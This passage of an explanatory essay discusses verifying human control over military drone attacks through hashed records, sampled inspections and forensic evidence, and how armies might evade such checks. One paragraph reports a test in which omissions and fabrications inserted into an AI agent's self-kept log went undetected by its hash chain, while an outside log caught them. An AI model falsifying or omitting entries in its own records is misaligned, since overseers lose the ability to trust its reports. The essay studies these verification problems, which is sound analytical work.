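Random checks are therefore better at exposing repeated unlawful attacks than a single one. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of 20 unlawful attacks, inspectors would need to check about 14% of all attacks. They would also have to choose the attacks after collecting the hashes, because an army that knew the selection in advance could take special care with those records.

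These figures hold only if the army logs every attack and inspectors can recognise a breach from the record. If inspectors recognise only half the breaches they see, their chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 64% to about 40%. If the army also fails to log half the unlawful attacks, the chance falls to about 22%. An army that cheats would try to keep all its unlawful attacks out of the log, and if it succeeded, inspectors would find no breaches even if they checked every record.

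Inspecting attacks would also take a lot of work in a large war. If an army carried out a million attacks, a 5% sample would contain 50,000 records. At ten records a day, one inspector would need 5,000 working days to check them, so finishing within a year would take more than 20 inspectors. If they checked only 500 records, and 20 of the million attacks were unlawful, they would have about a 1% chance of selecting at least one unlawful attack.

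### Attacks missing from the log

Recent work on AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, shows how serious missing entries are. In a test reported in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), testers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's own software kept about itself. The log used a chain of hashes, which exposes later changes to its entries, but this flagged none of the 28. An action that nobody recorded doesn't change any of the hashes, so they all still match. A separate log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. *Hearsay* (2026), which rates such logs, gives full marks only to a log that outsiders can check against something the logged software did not write.

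The glass box on board a large drone that returns to base provides a second record of this kind. If it shows a launch at 14:03:08 and the console recorded no command around that time, the army has to explain the discrepancy.

A small attack drone destroys its own box when it explodes. Altmann suggests that the drone send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. All the evidence is then at the station, so an army that disconnects the station's box leaves no second record to check its account against. This is a serious weakness, because one-way drones are now among the most common weapons in Ukraine. The original proposal dates from 2013, when discussions of armed drones were mostly about large aircraft that fired missiles and returned to base.

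Inspectors could try to account for the drones themselves, since the scheme requires armies to register every remotely operated weapon. If an army registered 10,000 one-way drones, has 6,000 left and logged 3,700 attacks, then 300 are missing. Crashes and jamming could easily explain that gap in a war, so it would be less alarming than a similar gap in a chemical plant.

Victims can sometimes supply the second record. If a drone hits a bus at 9:40 and a passer-by films it, inspectors can search the database for an attack at about that time. If they find none, the army may have omitted the attack, or the enemy may have carried it out, perhaps with a captured drone. Recording the place as well as the time would help, and Gubrud mentions this as a possibility.

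### Evidence that needs no cooperation

Kallenborn would rely on evidence that the attacking army does not control. The table sets out five kinds, with examples added.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A drone turns towards a truck a tenth of a second after it moves | Software was steering | The operator may already have chosen the truck, and an army can program its drones to react more slowly |
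| 200 drones adapt together to events | There was probably not one pilot for each drone | A programmed route can look similar, and a large army may have 200 pilots |
| A recovered drone contains logs, images or software | What the drone could do, and sometimes what it did | The army may have encrypted or erased the data, and whoever found the drone may have altered it |
| A drone has no radio receiver or control cable | Nobody could command it after launch | A person may have entered the target's coordinates beforehand |
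| An intercepted order tells a unit to use "auto mode" | Commanders intended to use autonomy | The phrase may refer only to steering, and the accuser may be unwilling to reveal its source |

A missing control link is therefore weaker evidence than Kallenborn suggests, unless investigators also find a camera or other sensor with software that could pick out a target.

Recovered drones are the most useful source of evidence in a war that uses millions of them, because many fail to explode. A drone's memory may hold its flight log and the last pictures from its camera. If investigators find an operator's command to attack a particular vehicle, they have nearly the same evidence as inspectors would get from a control station. But the drones they find may not be typical. If an army's autonomous drones hit their targets more often than its piloted ones, a larger share of them will be destroyed,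 and they will be underrepresented among the drones recovered.

Investigators also need to understand the drone's design and software. Kallenborn notes that they may have reference copies of the software in popular commercial drones, but not of military software. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, says that the Islamic State group built its own drones around widely available flight controllers, and predicts that 3D printing will produce more one-off designs. Each unfamiliar drone takes longer to analyse, and what investigators learn from it may not help them with the next.

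The two approaches work better together. Altmann treats very fast reactions, or a swarm that splits into more groups than people could plausibly control, as reasons to ask for an army's records. If a drone reacted in a tenth of a second, an innocent army could show that its operator had selected the truck ten seconds earlier. A guilty army would have to refuse, produce a fake prepared before the hash was made, or claim the record no longer exists.

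### Four hard cases

Outside observers would find it difficult to detect an operator who approves every suggestion within seconds, because a pause of a few seconds looks like a human decision. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told the magazine *+972* of spending about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army says its analysts examine each target independently. Records from the control station could help settle such a dispute because they would show what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it.

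Whether 20 seconds counts as human control would still depend on the treaty. Under Gubrud and Altmann's demanding standard, a commander must hold fire unless able to tell soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment" or on data that a machine has already processed. An officer who approves a target because the software has marked it would fail this test. So would many careful officers, because software processes nearly every thermal or radar image before anyone sees it. If the treaty only required a person to press a button, an officer who pressed it 300 times without looking would comply.

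The records could also mislead inspectors. They start just before the operator selects a target, so inspectors would miss the hour the operator may have spent watching the house. They also cover only attacks that went ahead. Suppose the software is wrong about one target in ten. An attentive operator who sees 300 suggestions should reject about 30, so if the operator rejected none, inspectors would have good evidence that nobody was really checking. But they could learn this only if the army also had to record rejected suggestions.

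A weapon that loses its link in flight causes a different problem. *Ukranian Drones*, a copy of a press report, describes a 2025 Ukrainian attack on a warehouse used by Russian soldiers. A drone called a Bumblebee kept flying towards the building once its operators no longer controlled it, adjusting its own direction and speed until it hit the wall. If the operators had already chosen that building, a recording made before the link failed could prove it. But if the drone was still searching for a target when the link failed, it selected its next target without them, and the control station would have no record of that selection.

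Jamming would therefore make many honest armies look suspicious. If drones lose their link in 30% of attacks, about 150 of 500 sampled records would lack data from the last part of the flight, and a cheating army could hide autonomous attacks among them. A stricter treaty could require the drone to break off unless it had received and stored the operator's selection before it lost contact. Armies that want autonomy to overcome jamming would probably resist this. An early selection can also become outdated. If a drone flies for ten minutes after the operator chooses a parked truck, people may have gathered around the truck by the time the drone arrives.

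A state may say that its missing records were destroyed. The hash proves that a record once existed, but the explanation may be true, because control stations are military targets. Suppose that in the example of 10,000 attacks, 20 were unlawful and the army deletes the records of all 20, while enemy fire destroys 2% of the other records. A sample of 500 attacks would then include about eleven with missing records, and only about one of those would be unlawful. If the treaty treated every missing record as a violation, it would repeatedly convict honest armies, but if it never did, armies could hide breaches by deleting the records.

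Inspectors could still become suspicious if 60 records were missing instead of ten, or if most of the missing records concerned attacks that victims had complained about. The treaty could also require the army to store an encrypted copy in a neutral country while keeping the key. The army might then claim to have lost the key, but a key is short and easy to copy, so its loss would be harder to blame on enemy shelling. States sometimes destroy evidence that might embarrass them. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of prisoners under interrogation, and American prosecutors later decided not to charge anyone for destroying them. Recovered drones have an advantage as evidence because the attacker can't delete data that its enemy already holds.

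In the fourth case, a person fully controlled an attack that killed far too many civilians. Inspectors would find the correct hashes, timestamps in the right order and a video of an officer carefully choosing the target. They would conclude, correctly, that the army had obeyed the rule on human control.

### What a proof of human control leaves out

The crew of the American gunship that attacked the hospital in Kunduz controlled its guns, and people ordered the missile strike that hit the school in Minab. If both attacks had used remotely operated drones, the scheme would have confirmed that people were in control, which nobody disputes.

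Conversely, an autonomous drone that sinks a warship far from any civilians would fail the test, though the attack might be lawful. The scheme is designed to enforce a new rule requiring human control over attacks, and can do little to enforce the existing rules on which attacks are lawful.

An army could use the same boxes to preserve evidence about the old rules. To cover precautions, the record would need to show the date and source of each piece of intelligence, what checks the staff made, which other weapons or times they considered, whether they warned civilians, and what they learned between approval and impact. Much of this happens hours or days before an operator selects a target, and often in another building. Such a record would also matter for attacks by piloted aircraft and cruise missiles, which the original scheme does not cover.

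Proportionality depends on what the commander expected, so the most useful record would be the staff's pre-attack estimate of civilian deaths. Hashing the estimate when it was made would prevent the army from revising it after learning the result. One strike that killed more people than expected would prove little. But if the staff predicted 150 civilian deaths in total over 200 strikes and investigators later counted 900, the army's method of estimating was clearly wrong. If the commanders saw the early results and kept using that method, they could no longer say that they had expected so few deaths.

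Recording the expected military advantage in a useful way would be harder. A planner could write "disrupts enemy logistics" on every form. A more specific entry, such as the number of drones a workshop makes in a month, would help a court much more, but it could reveal to the enemy what the army knows about the workshop.

Officers might also become less candid if they thought outsiders would read what they wrote. A lawyer with doubts about a target might raise them by telephone rather than in writing. Inspectors could compare the records with emails and interviews to find such gaps, but few armies would allow that.

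### Whether armies would hand over their records

Altmann thinks the technical obstacles are small. Armies already record their remotely controlled attacks, so they would mainly need to add the glass boxes and the hashing software. Altmann expects these to cost very little compared with the weapons. This seems reasonable for a large drone that costs millions of dollars, but for a one-way drone that costs a few hundred, even a cheap extra part or a few extra seconds of transmission under jamming would matter.

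No field trial of the scheme is known yet. In 2024 Altmann called for simulations of the glass boxes, rules for drones that destroy themselves, and a systematic study of how states might cheat. Altmann also suggested that governments later test the hardware together, as Britain and Norway did with methods for verifying that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead.

Diplomats have discussed only a much weaker version. During the talks in Geneva in September 2026, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states "should retain records such as operational logs", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The logs would have to be good enough for states to review how their autonomous weapons had worked. The proposal did not mention hashes, foreign inspectors or any duty to show the logs to anyone else.

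The speaker offered this as a way to save traceability, which several delegations disliked as a general requirement. Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted to keep the word. The United Kingdom objected that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing an AI system's data and decisions, not to finding the person responsible, and that "explainable" would be clearer. But an army can have software that explains its choices well and still keep no record of the explanations. According to Human Rights Watch, the references to traceability were removed before the report was finished.

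Governments also disagreed about who should investigate. The draft referred to "internal mechanisms", and Mozambique supported letting each state decide how its own would work. Peru could accept dropping the word "internal". Ukraine said the duty to investigate did not belong only to the state concerned. Ukraine has an interest in outside investigation of Russian attacks, but it also flies huge numbers of drones, so such a rule would require it to produce many records.

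States also disagree on what the records should prove. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a draft paragraph that listed several parts of human control, including a responsible chain of command in which a person can assess whether an attack is legal. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it did not understand the text as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. If each government defines human control for itself, even a genuine record may not settle whether a person was in control.

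An honest state has a reason to release records, since they could clear it of a false accusation. In theory this could put pressure on other states to release theirs, because a refusal would look like guilt. But innocent states also have secrets to protect. Drone video shows how well the camera works, how high the drone flies and how its operators choose targets. Waiting a year would make the tactics less sensitive, but a year is not long in a war like the one in Ukraine, and the army may use the same camera for a decade.

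Past practice is not encouraging. The Pentagon released video of the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul only after *The New York Times* sued for it, and by then it had already admitted the strike was a mistake. In that case, American courts could apply American public records law. An international organisation could not force an unwilling army to release such video, and neither could journalists in most countries.

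Cryptography could reduce how much an army has to reveal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let rivals track nuclear warheads without learning their secrets. An army could similarly divide each attack record into parts and hash them separately. It could then show inspectors the times, the commands and the film of the operator's hands, and withhold the drone's own video. That might be enough to prove that someone gave the command, but it would not show whether the person on the operator's screen was armed.

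The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, concludes from older arms control treaties that rules on AI are more likely to succeed with several modest checks than with very intrusive ones. Requesting a few old records is less intrusive than inspecting source code, so it may be one of the more realistic options. States could also begin without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. Two rivals could try this with recordings of a few hundred attacks by one type of large drone.

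States may not have long to introduce checks on human control. Altmann argued in 2024 that a ban was still realistic because armies did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, but that this could change within a few years. By November 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, activists said that armed forces had already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. An army that relies on such drones has no human decision to record for their strikes.
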